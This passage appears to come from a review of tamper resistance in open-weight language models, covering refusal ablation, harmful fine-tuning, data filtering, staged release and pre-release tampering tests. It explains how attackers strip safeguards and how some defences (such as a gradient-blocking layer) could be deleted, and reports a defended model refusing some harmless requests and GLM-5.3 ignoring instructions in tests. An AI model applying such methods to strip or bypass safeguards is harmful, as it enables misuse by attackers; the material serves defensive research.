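*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, supports the broader finding. It tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, a small model whose developers had built safety into pretraining, and an ordinary 9-billion-parameter Qwen. Harmful responses increased substantially when the researchers removed refusal from the activations, and also when they combined system prompts with prefilling, as described earlier. The study recommends testing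 a model against changes to its prompts, activations and weights before release.

### Training against ablation

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It follows the same idea as TAR but simulates ablation instead of fine-tuning. During training, the computer finds the refusal direction at every layer and picks the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then applies that edit to get the altered weights θ̃ and computes two losses:

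L_ar = −log(CE(θ̃, harmful answers) + ε)

L_ret = CE(θ, refusals)

CE is the model's average prediction error, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Lowering L_ar makes the edited model worse at producing harmful answers, while lowering L_ret keeps the unedited model refusing. Training adds the two gradients, counting the second twice, and uses the sum to update the original weights.

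On the small Gemma model, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%. It also lowered the rate from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. The protected models also resisted prefilling better. But with ART alone, Gemma refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

On Llama 3.1 8B, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65%, but a fine-tuning attack succeeded on 77% of requests with or without it. Combining ART with TAR gave the best overall result, with success rates of 67% for ablation and 43% for fine-tuning, though an attacker could still use ablation to get answers to most requests.

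Other defences against ablation are meant to distort the attacker's calculation. Russinovich describes one that plants a false signal in the activations, so that the attacker finds and removes the wrong direction. When an attacker who knew about the defence estimated the direction again, the attack's success rate returned to 65%.

### Spoiling the answers instead

All of these defences try to preserve refusals or remove knowledge. Another defence lets the attacker remove the refusals but makes the answers unreliable. Casper and colleagues discuss teaching a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures, but warn that these beliefs often fail to carry over to related questions and can have side effects on other knowledge. In Russinovich's *Fool's Gold*, the model instead learns to give false answers only after someone has tampered with it.

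He started from the answers that each model gave to hazardous requests after ablation. A language model then rewrote each one so that one critical detail was wrong and everything else looked the same. Training minimises three losses together:

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 · L_KL

L_decoy trains the model to give the false answers when the refusal direction is removed, as it would be after an attack. The other two losses apply with that direction intact. L_refuse preserves the original refusals, and L_KL keeps answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model. In a second stage, Russinovich repeatedly attacked the model, had a judge sort its answers into flawed and usable ones, and used DPO to make the flawed ones more likely.

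A model can learn behaviour that depends on whether it has been attacked. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce a harmless marker phrase while a simulated ablation attack was active. On new prompts, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of the normal model's responses and in 99.98% of responses after a real ablation. When he instead trained the phrase into the model in its normal state, it appeared in 78% of responses before the attack and 0.14% after it.

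In the main test, a language model judged whether each answer to a chemical or biological request contained a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. Russinovich also tested an attacker who generates 64 answers to the same request and combines the details that appear most often.

| Model after ablation | Flawed answers without the defence | Flawed answers with it | Correct procedure recovered from 64 answers |
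|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | No valid measurement |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

All eight models except the smallest, Qwen3.5 9B, met the study's criteria. The share of flawed answers is a poor measure on its own. For example, half of Qwen3.5 27B's answers were wrong, but the errors varied while the correct details recurred, so combining many answers recovered a full procedure for most requests. These figures are imprecise because the recovery tests covered only 24 requests per model.

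The defence held up better than most against further training that doesn't supply correct information. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance removed Qwen3 14B's refusals but left fatal flaws in 63% of its answers, since a confident false answer earns the same reward as a true one. Fine-tuning on correct, harmless material lowered the share of flawed answers from 83% to 42%. But the answers had mostly become vaguer, and they still got about 16% of the critical details right.

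Training on hazardous answers from another model did much more to repair it. The share of flawed answers fell to 30%, and the share of correct details rose to 38%, compared with 53% for the undefended model after ablation. An attacker with a second model that knows the subject can therefore get around much of the defence, even without checking that model's answers. The defence fails completely if an undefended version of the same model is already public. It also does nothing against a prompt that gets the unmodified model to answer, because the false answers appear only after tampering.

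The measured benefit also depends on the judge. A specialist who reviewed a sample of answers agreed with 86% of the language-model judge's verdicts that an answer was fatally flawed, but found serious flaws in many answers the judge had passed. These included answers from undefended models, so adjusting for the specialist's judgements cut the estimated benefit of the defence to about half.

A false answer can itself be dangerous. In another check, 6.9% of the defended models' answers contained changes that might make a procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of answers that were flawed without the defence. Such changes could also harm people who download a modified copy without knowing that its developer trained it to mislead attackers. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and he argues that a developer who did would have to warn users that altered copies may confidently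 state falsehoods.

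## Filtering the training data and withholding part of the model

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model has knowledge the attacker wants. Developers can use two defences that don't depend on refusals surviving an attack. One is to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the pretraining data. The other is to withhold part of the model, at least for a while, so that outsiders can't freely change or use all of it.

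### Leaving hazardous biology out of pretraining

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about hazardous biology. Having a language model read each of the hundreds of millions of documents in a pretraining collection would be expensive, so they built a two-stage filter.

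In the first stage, a program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review, so they stay in the data. In the second stage, a small language model trained on labelled examples reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as hazardous. This stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the main model.

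The researchers compared two filters. The stronger one skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones. The weaker one did the same for the first 500 billion training tokens but used both stages for the last 50 billion. Neither filter noticeably lowered scores on tests of common sense, reading or academic knowledge outside biology.

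O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts the activations for hazardous text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models therefore seem to have lacked the knowledge, unlike the unlearned models described earlier.

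The researchers also designed the test more carefully than usual. On the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version before tampering.

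These were base models without instruction training, and they were weaker than other open models of their size.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run of 305 million tokens costs about $50. They conclude that an attacker could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 if suitable training data is available.

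O'Brien and colleagues think data is the more serious obstacle. The documents and test questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce and covered only relatively harmless subjects. The team suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get expert help, but nobody has measured how good the data needs to be.

For some models, the filtered data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, much as language models are trained on text, but left out viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and had little effect on their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which come from a public database, restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79.

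The filter's effect also varied between virus families, which an average over all viruses would have hidden. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by how well the model's ranking of the mutations matched laboratory measurements (1 is a perfect match). In the largest model, filtering lowered the score by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

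### Filtering individual words

Dangerous material can appear in otherwise harmless documents. A news report about a war may contain one sentence on how a disease spreads, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

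A classifier marks each token t with mₜ = 0 if it is medical and mₜ = 1 otherwise. The training loss becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

so the model gets no reward for predicting medical tokens. In a stronger version, the researchers also replaced these tokens with a placeholder, so that the model never saw them.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

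These figures measure how little a filtered model knows, not how hard it is to teach. In fine-tuning tests, the placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. That advantage is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford measured how well the models predicted medical text. A model can get better at this by learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers before it learns many facts.

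A developer can sometimes still teach a filtered model to refuse. After the same refusal training, the placeholder model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the removed documents as negative examples. Their models train normally on filtered data, but after every 50 steps they take one step that makes medical text harder to predict:

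θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_medical(θ)

The plus sign reverses ordinary training, and c sets the strength of the step. This is a simple way to run a tamper-resistance method during pretraining, as Casper and colleagues had suggested. The table shows how many tokens of medical fine-tuning a model with about 1 billion parameters needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed |
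|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression steps | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as long as with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Suppression had little effect on general text prediction. But 2 million tokens is still very little training, and as the attack continued, the suppressed model's results on medical questions converged with those of the token-filtered model. The method has not yet been tested on models as large as current open-weight models.

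Teaching false information during pretraining has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues added altered documents about hazardous biology to the last stage of training and found no convincing improvement over filtering. The filtered models sometimes scored higher on the test afterwards, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with the subject.

### Where filtering works poorly

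OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says only that the company removed "certain harmful data" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects from the pretraining data for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

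The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. However, the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data, and a model can learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain, so the result is weaker evidence about what a strict filter would have done.

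According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for simpler tendencies such as toxic language and willingness to answer harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic material, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

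O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They suggest that being rude or agreeing to a request takes no specialised facts, so a model can learn the necessary words and patterns from harmless text, then learn to combine them from a few examples. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training, and it does little to stop an attacker from removing refusals.

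Hacking skills are hard to filter out because attackers and defenders rely on the same understanding of programming, operating systems and networks. To fix a flaw in a program, a defender first has to find it and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit such skills without also removing useful ones.

GLM-5.3 shows that post-training can also strengthen a model's dangerous abilities. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), states that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from post-training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws in simulated environments,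 and that its ability to exploit them then grew more than the company intended. A stricter pretraining filter might have weakened this ability, but Z.ai would also have had to restrict what the model practised in post-training.

### Looking up what the model doesn't know

A model can use a fact that was filtered out of its training data if the fact is in its prompt, and a search tool can put it there. Filtering doesn't remove the general ability to read, which the model needs to be useful.

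O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract, which contained the answer. With the abstract, filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But none of the defended models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

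The experiment may overstate the danger because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them given the abstract, and a person who can find the right document may not need the model. Harder tasks require someone to know what to search for, judge conflicting sources and notice when a step is missing. Human experts do this better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues expect that models with knowledge of a field may also search better than models without it. They know of no study that tests this directly in large models.

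Filtering therefore protects most when the dangerous information is hard to find or takes expertise to combine. The gap can be useful for companies that keep their models closed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a restricted database only for trusted users.

Maiwald and colleagues describe another way to serve both groups. During training, the developer directs what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a chosen subset of the weights. Deleting that subset produces a version for the public, while trusted users can use the complete model. Unlike ordinary filtering, this method produces both versions from one training run, but the public version is still vulnerable to fine-tuning with outside data.

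### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay giving outsiders the whole model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a continuum between fully closed and fully open. In a staged release, a small group tests the model first, a larger group may then use it through an API, and the weights come out last. Until then, the developer can watch how people use the model and can still change it or cancel the release. Staging delays the release and requires the developer to run the service, and its protection ends when the weights come out.

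Z.ai followed this pattern with GLM-5.3. It gave security partners access after announcing the model on 14 August 2026, and released the weights on 28 August. The model card says that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

DeepLearning.AI's article reports that Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while it was still withholding the main model's weights. Flash later produced the $20.40 Chrome exploit in Anthropic's tests.

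The final stage also included little control over users. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence allows anyone to run the model locally, fine-tune it and use it commercially. It requires a security review only of organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. The model's download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

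A delay can still help if defenders use it to fix flaws that the model can find. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Two weeks is much less time to find flaws, write repairs and get users to install them, and Z.ai has not shown how much its partners achieved in that time. The delay did not protect the safeguards in the weights, since Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals within about a month of the release.

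### Keeping part of the computation out of reach

Some technical arrangements let people use a model on their own machines without giving them all of it in usable form. Casper and colleagues treat these arrangements as possible intermediate steps in a staged release, because a model that nobody can run independently isn't open-weight in the usual sense.

In split inference, the user's machine runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the rest. If the user holds the first k of N layers, each new token takes two steps:

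h = layers 1 to k, applied to the text so far (user's machine)

next token = layers k + 1 to N, applied to h (developer's server)

The developer can monitor use and shut down the server, but every token requires a trip across the network. At a twentieth of a second per trip, this would add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer.

The user also sees the hidden layers' inputs and outputs, and can train substitute layers to imitate them. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. Nobody knows how much harder this gets as the model or the hidden share grows. Hiding more layers should make copying harder, but it also leaves less of the model open. Because the user controls h, they could remove a refusal direction from it before sending it on, so hiding layers doesn't automatically protect refusals.

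Hardware locking ties a model to certified chips that check whether it may run on them. It avoids constant network traffic, but users need specialised, secure hardware, which smaller organisations may not be able to afford. The protection also fails if someone extracts the weights in readable form, because they can then run the model elsewhere. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether the method would be practical for staged release and expect it to have niche uses at most.

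Encrypted inference uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't decrypt. As a toy example, suppose the secret code is to multiply every number by 7. The numbers 2 and 3 become 14 and 21, and a computer without the key adds them to get 35. The owner of the key then divides by 7 to get 5. Real schemes are far more secure and also support multiplication.

A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it. Users would then have to send each request to the developer, who could decline it. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Even if encryption became practical for models of that size, users would still depend on the developer's service.

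### Protecting a small part of the weights

A less restrictive idea is to leave most weights open to fine-tuning and protect only a small component. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, designed such a component to block learning from harmful examples. They insert an extra layer after the last transformer layer. Writing the residual stream h as a row of numbers, the layer computes

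O(h) = (h W hᵀ) h

where W is a fixed matrix. The part in brackets is a single number, so the layer only rescales h, and a second component, the inverse adapter, reverses the rescaling. The model's answers therefore stay almost the same. During fine-tuning, if G is the gradient that arrives at the layer's output, the gradient it passes back is

∂L/∂h = (G hᵀ) hWᵀ + (h Gᵀ) hW + (hWᵀ hᵀ) G

Every term contains hW or hWᵀ. If the developer chooses W so that both are zero for harmful examples, no gradient reaches the earlier layers and they learn nothing from those examples. Exact zeros would also make O(h) zero and leave the adapter nothing to restore, so in practice the researchers block the gradient when hW is below a set threshold.

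In six combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate stayed close to its original level after harmful fine-tuning. The attacks used only about 100 harmful examples and a single GPU. On one of the harder datasets, stronger protection also blocked more of the legitimate training.

The result depends on a threat model that excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component. Huang and colleagues argue that these attacks would require much greater resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and that an attacker with such resources could train a separate harmful model anyway.

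The first argument is weak for an ordinary download. The layer and its adapter are designed to cancel each other out when the model answers a request. An attacker who can identify them could delete both with little change to the model's answers, then fine-tune it without the block. That takes some knowledge of the design but very little computation. Marking the component as frozen doesn't help, because the attacker controls which weights the software changes.

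The researchers mention that encryption, or entangling the component with the rest of the model, might make it harder to remove, but they tested only the blocking, not a finished system that withstands removal. The assumption is much more reasonable on a developer's own fine-tuning service, where customers never control the software. It could also hold if the component runs on secure hardware or on the developer's server, though those methods have their own drawbacks.

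The assumption that the component stays in place is also reasonable for users who don't want to remove the protection, such as a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few harmful examples it hasn't noticed. But an attacker can leave the component in place and use directional ablation, which changes the open layers without using gradients from harmful examples, so a barrier to those gradients doesn't stop it.

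## Measuring the risk before and after release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do after someone modifies it. The usual safety test measures how often the released version refuses harmful requests. That is useful for a hosted model, because customers can use only that version. But an attacker who downloads an open-weight model can use a modified version instead.

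OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. Wallace and colleagues report that the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, so its score gave no information about its knowledge. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply, and to do better at biology, scored higher than the experts.

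*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three large developers of open-weight models had disclosed about their safety tests by mid-2025. Meta said it had evaluated Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it didn't publish its methods or results. Alibaba reported that Qwen 2.5 had low rates of compliance with harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations of R1. The researchers found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tried removing the models' refusals before testing. In August 2025, OpenAI published tests of gpt-oss with its refusals removed.

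Z.ai's security partners tested GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Benchmark scores are more informative than a refusal rate because they measure abilities that an attacker would want. They don't show how much of that ability survives an edit to the weights, or whether more training would increase it. Fasano and colleagues partly answered these questions when they removed the model's refusals, but only after the release.

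### What tampering tests can predict

A test that uses a limited set of attacks gives only a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. If s(a) is the success of attack a, T is the set of attacks the tester tries and A is the set of all possible attacks, then

max over a in T of s(a) ≤ max over a in A of s(a)

Trying more attacks can raise the left side, but the tester never learns how far below the right side it still is. To make the estimate more cautious, Che and colleagues cite structural engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times greater than anyone expects. Their equivalent for a language model is to attack it through its weights and activations, even if the eventual attackers will have only a chat window.

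They used the unlearning experiment described at the start, in which they had suppressed Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology with eight methods. They saved eight snapshots of the model while training with each method and added one public TAR model, for 65 versions in total. On each version, they compared the best of five prompt attacks with the better of two fine-tuning attacks that used biology papers or related text. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the knowledge as prompting did on 64 of the 65 versions.

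The researchers had chosen all of those prompt attacks themselves, so they also ran a stricter test. Team members affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute used a proprietary prompt attack whose details the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 versions. This supports using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, but the five exceptions show it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

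A cautious estimate may still be a poor guide to which of two models is more vulnerable to prompt attacks, because fine-tuning may recover nearly all the knowledge from both. The results of milder tampering correlated more closely with those of the prompt attacks. This tampering included perturbing the embeddings or later activations, deleting some of the weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text. Only the last two still showed a clear correlation with the institute's secret attack.

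Che and colleagues also built statistical models to predict how well the worst prompt attack would work on each version. With four other prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. It rose modestly, to 0.83, when the four predictors could include tampering attacks.

These results come from versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, many of them snapshots from the same training run, so the 65 data points provide much less independent evidence than 65 separate models would. In a smaller experiment on nine models trained to refuse or comply, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but there were too few models to establish a correlation.

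Developers of open-weight models have reason to run tampering tests because attackers will use the same methods. A basic test also takes little computation. A single update to the weights was enough to raise the biology score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

### The gap across model sizes

Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit to measure how much more dangerous a model becomes when it loses its refusals. Ideally, they would ask it realistic harmful questions and have experts check the answers, but a public set of such questions and correct answers would itself be a hazard. They therefore measured willingness and knowledge separately and multiplied them:

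effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

Compliance is the share of dangerous open-ended questions that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on a multiple-choice test about related but mostly harmless facts. The software scores this test by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, so it can measure the model's knowledge even if the model would refuse to answer. The safety gap is compliance times accuracy after the refusals are removed, minus the same product before.

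The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals by directional ablation and by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology questions, and the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama to about 85% in the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it.

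A simplified calculation with these figures shows why model size matters. Suppose the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of the questions before the attack and 95% after it.

| Model | Before | After | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.03 | 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.04 | 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 | 0.77 |

With their refusals intact, the two models look almost equally safe. In the measured results, the original Llama models scored below 0.05 at every size, except for Llama 3.3 70B, which was unusually compliant even before the attacks. After the attacks, scores rose with size for both Llama and Qwen. A developer who tests only the original versions could therefore miss most of the added risk from a larger model.

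The score is rough. It assumes that a model answers harmful questions as well as it answers harmless multiple-choice ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score overstates the danger if the model does worse on harmful questions. Guessing also earns 25% on the multiple-choice test, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25.

The score also doesn't measure the quality of written answers. On harmless trivia questions, a judge rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals', and the drop was smaller for larger models. Ablation barely affected quality, but the researchers couldn't apply it to the largest Llama on their hardware. Both model families date from 2024, and neither had special protection against tampering.

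### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Removing refusals cheaply shows what an ordinary attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate what a well-funded attacker could get from gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise who can collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

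They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. The biology training used a web browser and data that included material from experts. They compared the biology model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

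| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Questions on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
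| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity.

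The comparison with other open-weight models was less even. OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past those models' refusals where necessary, but it didn't give them the extra training it gave gpt-oss. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was limited and their supporting software simple, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

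The hacking results were weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges from security competitions, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss got through any of the five simulated networks without hints, and neither did o3. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

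Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws can make that many attempts in private, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

These results apply to one model from 2025 and one training effort. Z.ai's post-training of GLM-5.3 added far more hacking ability, but Z.ai was training a larger model at a developer's scale.

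OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss also relied on a judgement about marginal risk, the amount a release adds to what attackers already have. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss without its extra training, so withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers little. But the same reasoning, repeated over many releases, could allow a large increase in risk. If each of ten new models scores three points higher than the best one before it, the total gain is 30 points, yet every developer can say its own model changed little. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

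### Modified models on Hugging Face

After a release, researchers can observe some of what people do with the weights. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break this rule, because its maker may not have designed it for these purposes. Hugging Face therefore has to judge what a model is for, and the uploader's description is often the most obvious evidence.

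In early October, Hugging Face removed an edited version of GLM-5.3 that was advertised in its name for offensive hacking. Another edited GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions. According to the uploader, it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models from other uploaders also remained, including a version of GLM-5.3 described on its page as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

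A rule based on a model's stated purpose is easy to get around, since an uploader can rename the model without changing its weights. A ban on all models without refusals would be easier to apply consistently, but would also remove models people use for research, fiction or legitimate security work.

The count of 6,500 doesn't show how many people use these models or how much harm they cause. One edited model can account for many entries, because people upload copies in different formats and sizes. Uploaders write the labels themselves and may exaggerate or omit them. Edits that people never share don't appear in the count. Download figures would help a little, but one person can download a file many times, and a single download can serve thousands of users.

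The count also gives every model equal weight. By Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, an edited model with 1 billion parameters poses much less risk than one with hundreds of billions. One well-made edit of GLM-5.3 could pose more risk than thousands of edits of small, old models.

People who work with these models disagree about how much public distribution adds to the risk. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone was unhelpful. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, said that removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research established the method behind many of these edits, said he felt "a bit torn".

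### Government tests and the lag behind closed models

Government institutes have mostly measured what open-weight models can do, especially in hacking. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

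UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about the same model but found that the result depended on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tests of particular skills. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. UK AISI therefore gave a range of four to seven months.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which measures how many milestones a model reaches in turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. NIST reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2.

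GLM-5.3 soon overtook it. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, nearly double the leading open-weight score two months earlier, although CAISI may not have scored the two models in exactly the same way.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had reported a similar increase.

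Developing an exploit is only part of an attack, so it is also useful to test whole attacks. The security research firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a single success is generous, because an attacker on a real network may not get to start again after a failure. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would also hinder an attacker using it.

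Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary, even for the same model. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models in cyber ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The difference is unsurprising, given that UK AISI's estimates for a single model differed by three months between short and long tasks.

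Defenders with access to the best closed models have roughly this long to fix flaws before an open-weight model can find them. The assessments also go out of date quickly. By November, an uploader on Hugging Face was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to the model the institutes had tested in July.

### The dispute over actual harm

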